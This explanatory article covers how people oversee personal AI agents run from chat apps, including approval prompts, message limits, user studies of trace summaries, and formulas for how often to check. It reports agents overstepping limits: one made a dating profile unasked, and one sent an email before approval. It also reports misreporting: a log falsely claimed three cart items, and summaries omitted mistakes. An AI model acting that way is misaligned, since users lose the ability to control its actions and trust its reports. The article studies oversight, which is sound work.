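# Overseeing a personal AI agent through a chat app

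## How a personal agent is run from a chat app

A personal agent is an AI system that acts on one person's behalf in their accounts and on their devices. It can read and send email, change calendar entries, fill in web forms, buy things and, on some systems, run commands on a computer. Unlike a chatbot, which can draft an email for someone to send, an agent could in principle handle the whole exchange, from reading a colleague's message to sending the reply, as Ortutay explained in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026).

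During 2026, people began to run personal AI agents from messaging apps they already used with friends, including WhatsApp, iMessage and Telegram. The user texts a request, puts the phone away, and later gets a short reply or a yes-or-no question. Oversight here means the user's ability to notice an action, recognise that it is harmful or mistaken, and stop or correct it in time. Most of what matters for oversight happens between the request and the reply, when the user is usually looking at something else.

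### From a text message to an action and back

In an invented example that later sections return to, a user standing at a school gate texts an agent to tidy their inbox and move Thursday's flight to Friday morning. The agent has access to the user's email, airline account and saved payment card.

The text travels through the chat company's servers to a gateway, the program that passes messages between the chat app and the agent. The gateway checks who sent the message, because otherwise any stranger with the right number could command the agent. It then converts the message to a standard format, so the rest of the system can handle WhatsApp and iMessage texts the same way, and sends it to an AI model with the earlier conversation.

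The model produces only text, so it cannot act on an inbox directly. Some of that text consists of structured requests to tools, which are separate programs that search a mailbox, delete a message, open a web page or make a payment. Each tool returns a result, which the model uses to produce its next request. Tidying a neglected inbox might take hundreds of these rounds. When the task is finished, or the model mistakenly treats it as finished, the model writes a reply and the gateway delivers it to the chat thread.

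Caddy, a start-up whose assistant works inside iMessage, describes its version of this path in five layers. Its software identifies the sender and the messaging provider, builds a conversation turn that does not depend on the provider, sends requests to tools, pauses when an action needs approval, and delivers and stores the final reply once. The software waits for the user only when it needs approval, and otherwise the agent continues unless someone interrupts it.

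A task like this can produce several accounts of what happened. The trace is the step-by-step record of what the agent did and why. An action record is written by the software that carried out an action, not by the AI model. Examples are the mail program's log of a deletion and the airline's booking confirmation. The summary is the agent's own short report on its work, and it is normally what the user gets in a chat thread. For the inbox and the flight, it might be a cheerful message that everything is tidy and the new flight leaves at 9:10 on Friday.

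### OpenClaw and the services of late 2026

The best-known open-source agent of this kind is OpenClaw. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published it on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. By January it was called Clawdbot, which drew trademark complaints from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw three days later. By 2 March the project had 247,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, though a star is more like a bookmark than an installation. In February Steinberger announced a move to OpenAI and plans for a non-profit foundation to look after the project. The foundation released version 2.0 on 30 August.

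OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine, uses an outside model such as Claude or DeepSeek, and takes instructions through services like Signal, Telegram and Discord. The owner chooses which accounts it can access and can add "skills", which are folders of instructions for particular jobs. This flexibility made it popular with enthusiasts but worried many others. One of its maintainers warned that people who cannot use a command line should not run it, and in March 2026 the Chinese government moved to restrict its use in state agencies and banks.

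The commercial services that followed removed the need to install the agent. Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026 for adults in the United States, who can message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), each person's agent runs on a dedicated virtual machine, in effect a walled-off computer in Meta's cloud with its own browser. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half.

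Regular use was lower, at least in the early weeks. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cited internal data showing that, of the more than 4 million people who used Muse in some way, more than 3 million gave it at least one prompt a week. Many of the remaining million or so presumably read what Muse sent them and asked for nothing. None of these figures separates WhatsApp from Muse's own app, so they give only an upper limit on how many people supervise Muse by chat app.

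Instinct, which Noah Shinn founded in 2025, has no app. Users text, phone or email it, and it works through its own phone line and computer. It passed 100,000 users within weeks of an invitation-only launch, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Instinct's $10 Billion Bet* (2026). On 28 September it announced $1 billion of new investment at a valuation of $10 billion, as Dotson reported in *Everyday personal AI assistant startup Instinct raises $1B at $10B valuation* (2026).

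Shinn gave more figures in a podcast interview, which 龙 summarised in *“用户日增速10%”！成立仅1年* for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Users were increasing by about 10% a day. At that rate a user base grows about seventeenfold in a month, so the figure of 100,000 will soon be out of date. Transactions were running at more than $1 billion a year, half of them for travel, and 40% of users had shared a credit card within three weeks of joining. These are a founder's claims made on the day of a funding announcement, and 林 and 郑 noted in *没有App、14个人、免费用*, also for Wallstreetcn, that no third party had audited the credit card figure. Even if the figures are too high, many people are letting an agent spend their money on the basis of a text message.

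OpenAI was the last to add texting. It introduced "dots", always-on agents inside ChatGPT, on 29 September, and on 28 October it began letting some US subscribers reach them by iMessage or RCS, the successor to SMS. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), a dot also texts its user unprompted with updates that may be relevant, and the texts pass through Linq, an outside messaging provider. A company the user has never heard of may therefore handle these messages.

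### Watching, approving and hearing afterwards

A user can supervise an agent by watching it work. Muse's users can see its browser, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Someone following the flight change could therefore see the agent select Saturday instead of Friday and step in before it pays. But watching takes as long as the task does, and a person with that much time could often have changed the flight directly.

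Approving actions one at a time takes less effort. An approval prompt asks the user to allow or refuse a single proposed action. In ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature for dots, for example, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan, according to OpenAI's *release notes*. OpenClaw also has approval commands. Muse puts a separate program, which Meta calls Sentinel, between the agent and the internet. Sentinel checks each proposed action and allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user to decide. Users can also grant standing permissions, which let a class of actions run without asking again. In Muse, such a permission can cover one service, one transaction or a limited period, Axios reported.

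The agent can also finish the task before sending the user a summary. Oversight then happens at the next check-in, meaning any moment when the user looks at what the agent has done, whether or not the agent prompted it. Caddy's *AI assistant in iMessage* advertises the product with an exchange of this sort. The user asks the agent to move a dentist appointment to the new time in the surgery's email, and the agent replies with two sentences, giving the new time and confirming that the address and notes are still on the calendar entry.

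Sometimes an agent doesn't report what it has done. Jack Luo, a computer science student, set up an OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and connected it to platforms built for agents. He later discovered that the agent had created a profile on an experimental dating site and was screening possible matches, though he had not explicitly told it to.

Most services mix these arrangements, and an arrangement can fail without the user changing any setting. In *I've been using an AI agent for a month* (2026), Bhatia described using Instinct to work on a reply to a company's press representative. The agent sent the email while Bhatia was still deciding on the wording. Nothing bad came of it, but a user who believed the agent would wait for approval found out only after the email was sent.

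Running an agent through chat makes users more likely to learn what it did afterwards than to watch it work, for reasons that have little to do with how careful they are. A chat thread has no natural place for a live browser window or a list of 300 deleted emails, so anyone who wants to watch has to open something else. Marketing also plays a part. Meta advertises that Muse keeps working after people close the app. In the directory of its investor, Y Combinator, the start-up Caddy promises that its assistant will nudge the user about whatever needs attention, or "can just do it if you don't have time". People who choose a product because it works without them are unlikely to watch it.

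Frequent approvals also make an agent less convenient. Shinn's favourite example, according to 龙, is a user who records a voice message about needing to be in New York that night. Instinct books the flight in the preferred seat, then the hotel and the airport car, and updates the calendar. A separate prompt for each of these four actions would hand much of the admin back to the user. Meta's executives gave Axios a different reason for limiting prompts, which is that people who have to approve every small action may start to approve by reflex. Muse therefore asks about sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase, and lets lower-risk ones proceed if the user has authorised them before.

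This argument is based on how the products work, not on measurements of what users do, and some of it supports the opposite conclusion. A phone is the one device most people keep within reach, so a question sent there may get an answer from someone who would never have opened a dashboard on a laptop. Shinn describes Instinct phoning a user at 2:55 about a document that needs a signature by 3:00. A call like that is more likely to catch a problem than an unread email.

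The arrangement also has real benefits, and some of the people who report them have nothing to sell. Bhatia used Instinct over WhatsApp to track fares, claim missing airline points and gather insurance quotes, and wrote that many of these jobs would otherwise have kept being put off. The agent also began to help with important emails that had been going unanswered. Caplan (2026), in *How I'm Using AI Agents*, was testing twelve agents, which in one week booked train tickets and found an important contract that Caplan had overlooked. In TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, the reviewer Lance Ulanoff let Muse find an important missed message, help write the reply and send it.

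These are enthusiasts' accounts of a few weeks' use, so we can't use them to estimate how often agents make mistakes. But they do show that, for many of these tasks, a lightly supervised agent should be compared with nobody doing the task, because that was the realistic alternative, and a missed contract or an unanswered email also does harm.

### Four steps between a mistake and its correction

To keep track of where oversight by chat succeeds or fails, it helps to split it into four steps. The split is this reference's own device, not a finding from the research literature. Suppose an agent does something harmful, or is about to. For the user to avert the harm, some sign of the action has to appear where the user could see it. The user has to see that sign while there is still time to act. The user has to recognise that something is wrong. And the attempt to stop or reverse the action has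 to work. The chance that the user averts the harm is then

P(averted) = P(shown) × P(seen in time, given shown) × P(recognised, given seen) × P(stopped, given recognised)

Each probability applies only to the cases that got through the previous step, so the formula can multiply them without assuming the steps are independent. "Stopped" includes undoing an action, and "in time" means while undoing it would still help.

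Some invented figures show how the formula behaves. Let the four probabilities be 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7. Out of 1,000 harmful actions, 800 leave some sign in the chat. The user sees 400 of those in time, recognises 160 as mistakes and manages to stop or reverse 112. So

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.112

or about 11%. None of the four figures looks disastrous taken alone, and three of them are at least one half, yet nearly nine harms in ten get past the user.

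The product can never be larger than its smallest factor. With recognition at 0.4, the user would avert only 40% of harms even if every other factor were 1. Raising the first factor from 0.8 to 1, so that every harmful action left a sign in the chat, would raise the result only to 0.14, while doubling recognition to 0.8 would double the result to 0.224. In practice, the factors also affect each other. An agent that reported every deletion would raise the first factor but probably lower the second and third, since few people read 300 notifications with care.

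The ways of supervising differ in which factors they protect. An approval prompt largely protects the first two, provided it describes the action accurately, because the agent waits until the user has looked. Oversight then depends mostly on recognition. Live watching also protects the first two, but only while the user keeps watching. A summary afterwards leaves all four in doubt, and the last depends heavily on whether the action can be undone.

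The formula counts only harms that reach the user's side of the system, so it excludes actions that Sentinel blocks. It also doesn't penalize false alarms, so a user who refused every request would score very well, even though the agent would be useless to them.

Suppose the agent made two mistakes with the inbox and the flight. One of the old messages it deleted was a landlord's email about renewing a lease, and the Friday flight it booked doesn't include a checked bag. Its cheerful summary mentions the tidy inbox and the new flight but neither mistake. If the user asks about the lease that evening, the email is probably still in a trash folder, but someone else may already have booked the seat on Thursday's flight.

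## What a short message shows and leaves out

The agent's cheerful message about the inbox and the flight left out the landlord's email and the missing bag, though it had ample room for both. Most omissions happen when the model turns a long trace into a reply, before the message reaches the phone. Lack of room can explain what is missing from an alert on a locked phone, which may show only a few lines.

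### How much fits on a phone

A Telegram bot, which is an account run by a program, can send up to 4,096 characters in an ordinary message, according to Telegram's developer documentation. That is roughly 700 words of English. If an agent listed 300 deleted emails in one message, it would have 13 characters for each, enough for a sender's name but not a subject line. A caption under a picture, such as a screenshot of the airline's booking page, can have up to 1,024 characters.

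WhatsApp allows less text when a message has buttons. According to WhatsApp's *Interactive reply buttons messages*, a business can put up to three reply buttons below a text of at most 1,024 characters, and each button's label can have at most 20 characters. "Book without a bag" fits on a button, but the flight, the fare and the price of a bag have to go in the text above. Another type of message allows ten buttons, with the same limits on the text and labels. These rules are for outside businesses, and Meta, which owns WhatsApp, could set higher limits for Muse.

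In June 2026, Telegram raised its limit for bots, which can now send formatted messages of up to 32,768 characters, with tables and collapsible sections. The app puts a "Show more" button after about the first 8,000 characters, according to Graspil's *Telegram Now Supports Advanced Formatting* (2026). Messages also have a separate limit of 500 blocks, and each table row counts as one block, according to *InputRichMessage*, a page of grammY's documentation for bot programmers. A table of all 300 deleted emails would therefore fit in a single message, with about 109 characters per row, enough for the sender, the date and most subject lines. So on Telegram, at least, an agent could give the user the whole list without sending them to another app, though the user might not read far enough to see the landlord's email in row 212.

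The alert that announces a message has much less space. An iPhone displays an alert in two stages, according to Apple's *Customizing the Appearance of Notifications*. It first shows a banner with a title, a subtitle and two to four lines of text. The user must press the banner to see the full notification and any buttons, so someone who reads only the banner may miss a warning in the fifth line. According to Apple's *UNNotificationCategory*, the phone displays at most two of those buttons when space is short, and an app can supply placeholder text to replace the message if the user has turned previews off.

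Apple's software can also shorten the message again. According to Apple's support pages, the list of conversations in Messages on recent iPhones can show a machine-written summary of the unread texts in each one, and the iPad offers similar summaries of notifications. The user could then see a summary of the agent's own summary of its work, written by a second model that had no access to the trace. The first time a user of iOS 26 turns on summaries for news and entertainment apps, Apple warns in red text that they may contain mistakes, 9to5Mac reported.

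The chat shows all messages in a single thread, in order of arrival. Telegram puts a message's buttons directly below it, which keeps a question together with its possible answers. But the message still moves up the screen as new ones arrive, and by evening a report on the inbox could be several screens above a discussion of restaurants. Telegram's bots can divide a private chat into topics, so email and travel could have separate threads. This makes an old report easier to find, but the user then has more than one place to look.

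None of these figures measures how well people judge information on a phone. The experiments described below used an interface with several panels side by side, so applying their results to a small screen is an inference. A phone can display the same words, but comparing the agent's message with the airline's website means switching between apps and remembering what was on the last screen. This probably discourages checking, but the experiments didn't measure by how much.

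### How hundreds of steps become two sentences

Some agents record their work at several levels of detail, but a chat user normally gets only something like the final answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes Magentic-UI, a research system that operates a web browser for its user. Its display includes a plan, an entry for every action, a summary of each group of actions, screenshots taken at intervals, and a final answer.

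Suppose the agent that tidied the inbox kept a trace with the same levels. The bottom level has an entry for every search, every email opened and every one of the 300 deletions, such as "Deleted: J. Marsh, 'Renewal', received 14 months ago". One level up, the 300 entries become "Deleted 300 old messages", which omits the landlord's name. At the top, this becomes "Your inbox is tidy", which also omits the number of emails and the fact that the agent deleted them rather than filing them.

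Suppose an agent is rebooking a user's flight. It searches Friday's departures, compares four fares, picks the cheapest one before noon, clicks past a page that offers checked bags, and pays. The user reads that the new flight leaves at 9:10 on Friday. This message is accurate and answers the request, but it leaves out the other steps, including the skipped offer of checked bags. Most people would want a summary like this if nothing had gone wrong.

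A short message is likely to leave out the agent's errors of judgement more often than the problems it noticed. An agent that recognised the landlord's email as important would probably have kept it. An agent that mistook it for clutter has little reason to mention it. A problem the agent did notice, such as an airline page that took three attempts to load, has a better chance of getting into the report. Telling an agent to mention anything important therefore helps least with errors of judgement, because the instruction relies on the judgement that failed.

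### Omissions, false claims and unstated assumptions

A report like this can mislead the user in three ways, and the user needs different information to detect each one. It can omit a step that the agent took or should have taken, as it did with the deleted lease email. It can contain a false statement that something is finished. If the airline's website had refused the card and the agent had still written that the new flight was booked, the user would turn up on Friday without a seat. It can also depend on an unstated assumption, such as that the user would travel without a suitcase.

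Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw all three when they watched 12 people use Magentic-UI. The participants worked for a large technology company and were familiar with agents, but none had used this one. Each ran three tasks at once, which divided their attention roughly as other daily business divides a chat user's attention. The agent had to add a Hawaiian pizza to a shopping cart, save a recipe website's tuna appetisers to a spreadsheet file, and work out how much a family of four would save at the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes.

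Participants working with the agent got the pizza task wrong in one of nine completed attempts, the recipe task in five of ten and the aquarium task in ten of twelve. The researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors, so these figures don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use. They are better evidence of what people overlook, since the participants could read the full trace, look through the screenshots and watch the browser live.

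In most of the failed attempts at the recipe task, the agent never scrolled down to the website's appetiser section, although its heading was visible on the page. A list of the agent's actions would not show this omission.

The false statement came from the pizza task, in which one participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it. The cart contained only two, and it was visible in the browser on the same screen, a few centimetres from the log entry.

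In the aquarium task, most of the problems came from the agent's assumptions. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

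The layout of a website seems to influence such assumptions. For the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, the agent consistently assumed that the user was a Washington resident. For the aquarium, where residents have to tick a box, it consistently assumed that the user was not a resident. Similarly, if an airline's website selects "no checked bag" by default, an agent could book the flight without one, and it would not report this choice if it never treated the bag as a decision.

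Some gaps in a report are harmless. One participant, noticing that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes, decided that five was probably enough. People also disagreed about what a right answer would be. Of the three who noticed that the aquarium's price varies by day, one wanted the average, one the highest price and one the weekend price. An agent can't settle every such choice in advance, and asking about each one would annoy the user. It can only try to mention the choices that this user would care about.

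### Three ways to summarise a trace

The 12 participants found Magentic-UI's ordinary trace long and repetitive. One said that after missing the moment when something happened, "it's hard for me to go back". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore designed three shorter accounts and tested them on another group of 12, eight of whom had taken part before. They asked people to imagine that they had set a task, gone away and come back to a finished answer. Someone who opens a chat and finds the agent's reply is in a similar position, except that the participants knew their job was to check the answer.

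One design, Flowchart, showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. Citation was a short written account of the answer and how the agent reached it, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. Specification left out most of the process and listed requirements, which are conditions that must be true for the answer to be right, in a checklist, along with assumptions the agent had made. A requirement for finding a Friday train fare would be that the search covered Friday's trains. An assumption in finding the price of a museum membership might be that the family wouldn't bring guests.

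Each person judged three answers with each design, two wrong and one right, and could also say that there wasn't enough information. The full trace was always available. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Design | Right verdicts on wrong answers | Right verdicts on correct answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 391 seconds |
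| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 seconds |

Flowchart did worst on the wrong answers, and the participants' explanations suggest why. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. It often was, because the agent had gone to a sensible website and followed sensible steps, but had misread a price or skipped a condition within one of them. An outline of the process gives users a reason to trust the agent but little evidence that it carried out each step properly. A chat message such as "I checked Friday's flights and picked the best one" has the same weakness.

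Specification's lead is uncertain because each design had its own set of tasks, and Specification's may have been easier to judge. Specification also took more than two minutes longer per answer, and people consulted the full trace eight times while using it, compared with four times for Flowchart and twice for Citation. Some felt lost without an account of what the agent had done. On average, participants ranked the original, wordy interface first for helping them check an answer, although it came last for overall preference. They seem to have wanted the detail to be available but preferred not to read it.

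### Faster checking, but no more errors caught

For the last of the three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that combined the lists of requirements and assumptions with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if it was unknown whether the agent had, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking an item took the user to the highlighted passage or screenshot it was based on. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

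The researchers reported the results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages as a multiple of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results are spread. In its basic form,

g = J × (M_new − M_old) / s

where M_new and M_old are the averages with the new interface and the ordinary trace, s is the standard deviation of the two sets of results pooled together, and J is a correction slightly below 1 that stops small samples from exaggerating the difference. By the convention the researchers followed, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

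Take the time people needed when they correctly spotted a wrong answer. It averaged 270.8 seconds with the ordinary trace and 229.6 with the new interface. The pooled standard deviation is about 61.7 seconds and J is about 0.97, so

0.97 × (229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 ≈ −0.65

The minus sign means that people were faster, by about 41 seconds. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −1.54 to 0.12. It includes zero, so the gain in speed may be due to chance. Over all the answers, including those that people misjudged, they were only about 12 seconds faster (g = −0.29).

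People gave the right verdict on 37 of 48 answers with the new interface, only slightly more than the 35 of 48 with the ordinary trace (g = 0.18, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.94). Only one set of counts is consistent with all the published averages, and in it people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The two additional right verdicts came from people accepting correct answers. The redesign therefore made no difference in this sample to oversight, where the aim is to catch the agent's mistakes.

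The interface was meant to expose errors, but it made people more confident when they missed one. Their average confidence rose from 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale (g = 0.85). The interval for g runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the effect could be anything from negligible to very large, and that range may be too narrow because the same 12 people supplied all the judgements.

The ticks may be partly responsible, as the researchers suggest. Team members prepared the lists by hand and followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent's claim in the trace to have met it was false. The new interface rearranged the agent's claims and made them easier to navigate, but added no independent evidence that they were true. One participant was wary of this, saying that a tick made the system look "100% confident".

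We can't assume that the figure of 13 in 24 applies to chat. Participants had a full browser, and many did the task again themselves, which few people would do when using an agent to save time. The researchers also favoured questions that a single screenshot couldn't settle. On the other hand, participants were checking answers to somebody else's questions. The owner of the inbox knows whether they are travelling with a suitcase and who their landlord is, and would recognise a mistake about either at once if the message mentioned it.

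The agents in these experiments are also out of date. The study of the three designs used runs with GPT-4o, and the final one used GPT-5. Current models would presumably make fewer errors, but that wouldn't make people better at finding the ones that remain.

### Records from the software that did the work

One remedy is to show the user records of what was done instead of the agent's account of it. In the pizza case, the shop's cart was such a record, and it listed two items. If the user had received the cart's contents instead of the agent's description, they would not have received the false claim. Similarly, an airline that refuses a card issues no booking reference, so the message to the user would visibly lack one.

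For this to work, the record has to reach the user by a route that the model can't alter. If the model copies the airline's confirmation into its own message, it can make mistakes or drop the line about baggage. The gateway could attach the original instead, since WhatsApp's button messages can carry a document or an image above the text. Ordinary software could also compare the model's message with the airline's record before the user sees either, and flag a message that contains the words "flight changed" if there is no matching confirmation.

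Records have to establish whether an action succeeded. An entry showing that a mail program accepted a message for sending doesn't prove that anyone received it, and one showing that a payment page loaded doesn't prove that the payment went through. A list of technical commands would be worse, since most users couldn't tell what the commands had done.

Action records also help less with omissions than they might appear to. The mail program's log would certainly include the deletion of the landlord's email, but the user would have to find that line among 300. A step the agent skipped, such as reading the recipe section it never scrolled to, would not be in the log, so somebody would have to know what should have happened and notice that it hadn't.

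Confirmations help least when the agent has wrongly assumed what the user wanted. An airline's confirmation might well state "no checked baggage" accurately, but the airline has no record of whether the user wanted to check a bag.

### Requirements and assumptions in a chat message

Lists of requirements and assumptions are meant to address that difference. For the flight, the requirements would be that the new flight leaves on Friday morning and that the user no longer holds the Thursday seat. The assumptions would include the missing bag. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people liked seeing the assumptions spelled out and sometimes used them to find errors. Several thought the lists would help more in daily life than in the study. One participant preferred the Specification design because it showed what the agent couldn't find, while the other two designs made the result seem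 more certain than it was.

On their own, these lists can be wrong, like any account that comes from the agent. If the card was refused, "Flight moved to Friday: done" is as false as the sentence it replaces. Linking each requirement to an action record would fix this, because a tick would appear only when the airline had issued a new booking. The final experiment didn't test that combination. It is the obvious next thing to try, since it would also keep the layout that people found easier to use.

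A chat service would also need a model to write the list of assumptions, which people did by hand in the experiments. The model would have to recognise its own assumptions, and the Seattle examples make it doubtful that it could. A separate model that compares the request with the finished booking might do better, though it could also make mistakes. Two participants worried when a list contained few or no assumptions, since it was probably incomplete. A reader who took a short list to mean that the task was simple would be wrong.

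The list can't include everything, either. The agent also assumed that Friday meant this Friday, that the user wanted the same airport, that an aisle seat would do, and that the saved card was the right one to charge. A list of all these assumptions would be nearly as tiring to read as the trace, and participants already complained about the amount of text in the final interface. One predicted checking only some of the requirements because there were too many. Adding detail makes the chat more likely to contain a sign of the mistake but makes the user less likely to notice it, and cutting detail has the opposite effects. Changing the message's length therefore helps only if its contents are well chosen.

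A well-chosen summary needs very little space. This invented message could replace the agent's cheerful summary: "Your Friday 9:10 flight has no checked bag. I deleted 300 emails, including 4 from people you have replied to." At 110 characters, it uses about a ninth of what WhatsApp allows in a message with buttons. It leaves out the good news, which the user can take for granted, and puts the most urgent exception first, where it is most likely to appear in a banner on a locked phone.

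Both exceptions can be found without the model recognising a mistake. A program could find the four emails by comparing the deletion log with the user's sent mail, and the missing bag by comparing the new booking with the old one. Fixed rules like these will miss some mistakes, such as a deleted email from a landlord the user has never written to, and rules that are too broad would fill the message with false alarms. But they make different errors from the model, so they are worth using alongside the model's judgement.

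The remaining detail can go underneath for anyone who wants it, in a collapsible section on Telegram or a file attached to a WhatsApp message. Participants asked for roughly this, an overview they could open for more detail. Yet several people in the first group examined the trace only if something in the final answer looked wrong, and one noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. People mostly won't read the detail beneath a reassuring first line, so any sign of trouble has to be in the part they see without tapping.

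Chat has one advantage over the research interface here, because it lets users easily question the agent about its decisions, as three participants in the final study wanted to do. A user could text "Did you delete anything from my landlord?" and have an answer in seconds. The agent should search the mail program's deletion log before answering, because the model might otherwise repeat its original account. Even then, the question would mainly help someone who already had a reason to think of the landlord.

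## How long a mistake runs between check-ins

A user who has no reason to ask about a mistake will find it at a later check-in, if at all, and some mistakes keep doing harm until then. Suppose an agent buys the user's parking every morning, and one day it starts buying £25 tickets for a car park on the wrong side of town. If the user reads the payment messages that evening, the loss is £25, but after a fortnight it is £350.

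Engineers in factories and control rooms developed formulas for estimating how long a mistake lasts and how often it is worth checking for one, decades before AI agents existed.

### Supervision as sampling

Someone who checks a gauge now and then has to guess what happened between glances. *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (Sheridan, 1970) gives a procedure for deciding how long to wait before looking again. The supervisor resets the controls after each glance, using the best information available, and tries to get the most value from the whole process. The procedure relies on preposterior analysis, or estimating what information is worth before getting it. The supervisor considers everything the next glance might reveal, works out how much better the resulting decisions would be on average, and weighs that gain against the burden of looking.

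Each check-in takes a chat user a minute or two of reading and interrupts whatever they were doing. The user can then adjust the agent's instructions and permissions. On this account, a check-in that couldn't change anything the user does has no value, even if it feels reassuring.

People don't necessarily choose good intervals between checks. In *Supervisory sampling and control* (Sheridan and Rouse, 1972), participants predicted a randomly fluctuating signal and were penalized for each sample they took and for inaccurate predictions. They tended to avoid long intervals even when these were best. If that carried over to chat, users would check their agents too often. But the signal never stopped changing, whereas an agent may work well for weeks, and people tend to check less when that happens.

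### How long an agent can be left alone

Robotics researchers approached the same problem by asking how long a person can ignore a robot. In Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, neglect tolerance describes how a robot's effectiveness falls as time passes since a person last attended to it. Neglect time is how long the robot can go before its effectiveness drops below a chosen minimum. With neglect time NT and interaction effort IE, which is roughly the time a person spends on the robot at each visit,

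attention demand = IE / (IE + NT)

fan-out = (IE + NT) / IE

Attention demand is the share of a person's time that one robot takes. Fan-out is the number of robots one person can run at once. An agent that needs two minutes of attention after every 58 minutes alone has an attention demand of 2/60, or about 3%, and a fan-out of 30. At that rate, the twelve agents Caplan was testing would take 24 minutes of every hour. The real figure would probably be higher. Olsen and Goodrich expect interaction effort to rise with the number of robots, because the person has to remember what each one was doing.

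In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested these ideas with simulated robots searching a maze. They found neglect time hard to use because people stepped in before it ran out, some because they saw a robot heading for a dead end and others because they didn't trust it to get round an obstacle. So they measured activity time instead, which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. They divided this by interaction time to get fan-out.

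In a test by Olsen and Wood, eight people raced for cash prizes, each directing 18 robots through a maze. They kept an average of 1.5 robots active when the robots stopped at obstacles, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a route around nearby obstacles. Olsen and Wood then halved the width and height of the display in pixels, so that people had to scroll to see the whole maze. Interaction effort rose by between 25% and 46%, depending on the type of robot, and the average number of active planning robots fell to 4.0. People using a chat app also have to scroll to find out what an agent has been doing.

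Unlike the robot in the maze, which visibly stopped when it needed help, the parking agent keeps buying its useless ticket every morning. Olsen and Goodrich recognised this problem in a robot that speeds towards its target but is about to enter a dead end, so that it appears effective while making negative progress. For a personal agent, neglect time would be better defined as how long the user can look away before the expected harm from unnoticed mistakes exceeds what they would accept. Calculating it requires estimating how long mistakes last.

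### The average delay before a mistake is caught

Suppose the user checks every T hours, and each check has a probability d of catching an ongoing mistake. A mistake can begin at any moment between checks, so the next check is T/2 hours away on average. If that check misses the mistake, the next one comes T hours later.

The average number of checks needed is 1/d, just as it takes two tosses of a coin on average to get a head. The first check comes after T/2 hours and each later one adds T, so

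mean delay = T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2)

With a check every eight hours and a 50% chance that each check catches the mistake (d = 0.5), the mean delay is 8 × (2 − 0.5) = 12 hours. If every check caught the mistake, the mean would be four hours. A mistake that costs £25 a day would therefore cost £12.50 on average with d = 0.5. Some delays would be much longer than 12 hours, since three checks in a row would miss one mistake in eight.

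The value of 0.5 for d may be too high. People in the last experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues caught only about half of the wrong answers, even though they were looking for errors. A user glancing at a summary in a supermarket queue would probably do worse. With d = 0.25, the mean delay would rise from 12 hours to 28.

Factories use the same formula. Murthy and Rambabu (1997), in *Design & Application of Economical Process Control Charts*, considered machines that slip out of adjustment and make faulty parts until testing catches the problem. They calculated the time from the fault to the warning as the sampling interval divided by the chance that a sample reveals the fault, minus about half an interval. They also added an allowance for the time it takes to test the sample.

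### How often to check

More frequent checks shorten the delay but take up more of the user's time. Let c be the cost of one check, λ (lambda) the average number of new mistakes per day and h the harm that each one does per day. T is now in days. If every check succeeds, a mistake lasts T/2 days on average, and the total daily cost is

c/T + λhT/2

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

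T = √(2c / (λh))

Suppose a check takes 50p of the user's time, the agent makes one lasting mistake every hundred days (λ = 0.01), and a mistake costs £25 a day. The best interval between checks is then √(1 / 0.25) = 2 days. At that interval, checks cost 25p a day, and mistakes cost the same on average.

If checks sometimes fail, T/2 has to be replaced by the longer delay, T(1/d − 1/2), and the best interval becomes

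T = √(c / (λh(1/d − 1/2)))

With d = 0.5, it falls to about 1.15 days, or 28 hours. A user whose checks are less reliable should therefore check more often. The table gives the combined daily loss in time and harm for several intervals.

| Time between checks | Every check succeeds | Half of checks succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | £2.03 | £2.09 |
| 1 day | £0.63 | £0.88 |
| 1.15 days | £0.58 | £0.87 |
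| 2 days | £0.50 | £1.00 |
| 7 days | £0.95 | £2.70 |

Checking more often recovers only a small part of the loss from unreliable checks. A user whose checks work half the time can cut the daily cost from £1.00 to 87p by checking every 28 hours instead of every two days, but reliable checks would cut it to 50p. A fully reliable check would be worth using even if it took up to three times as long. For the parking agent, opening the car park's receipt once is probably better than reading the agent's summary twice.

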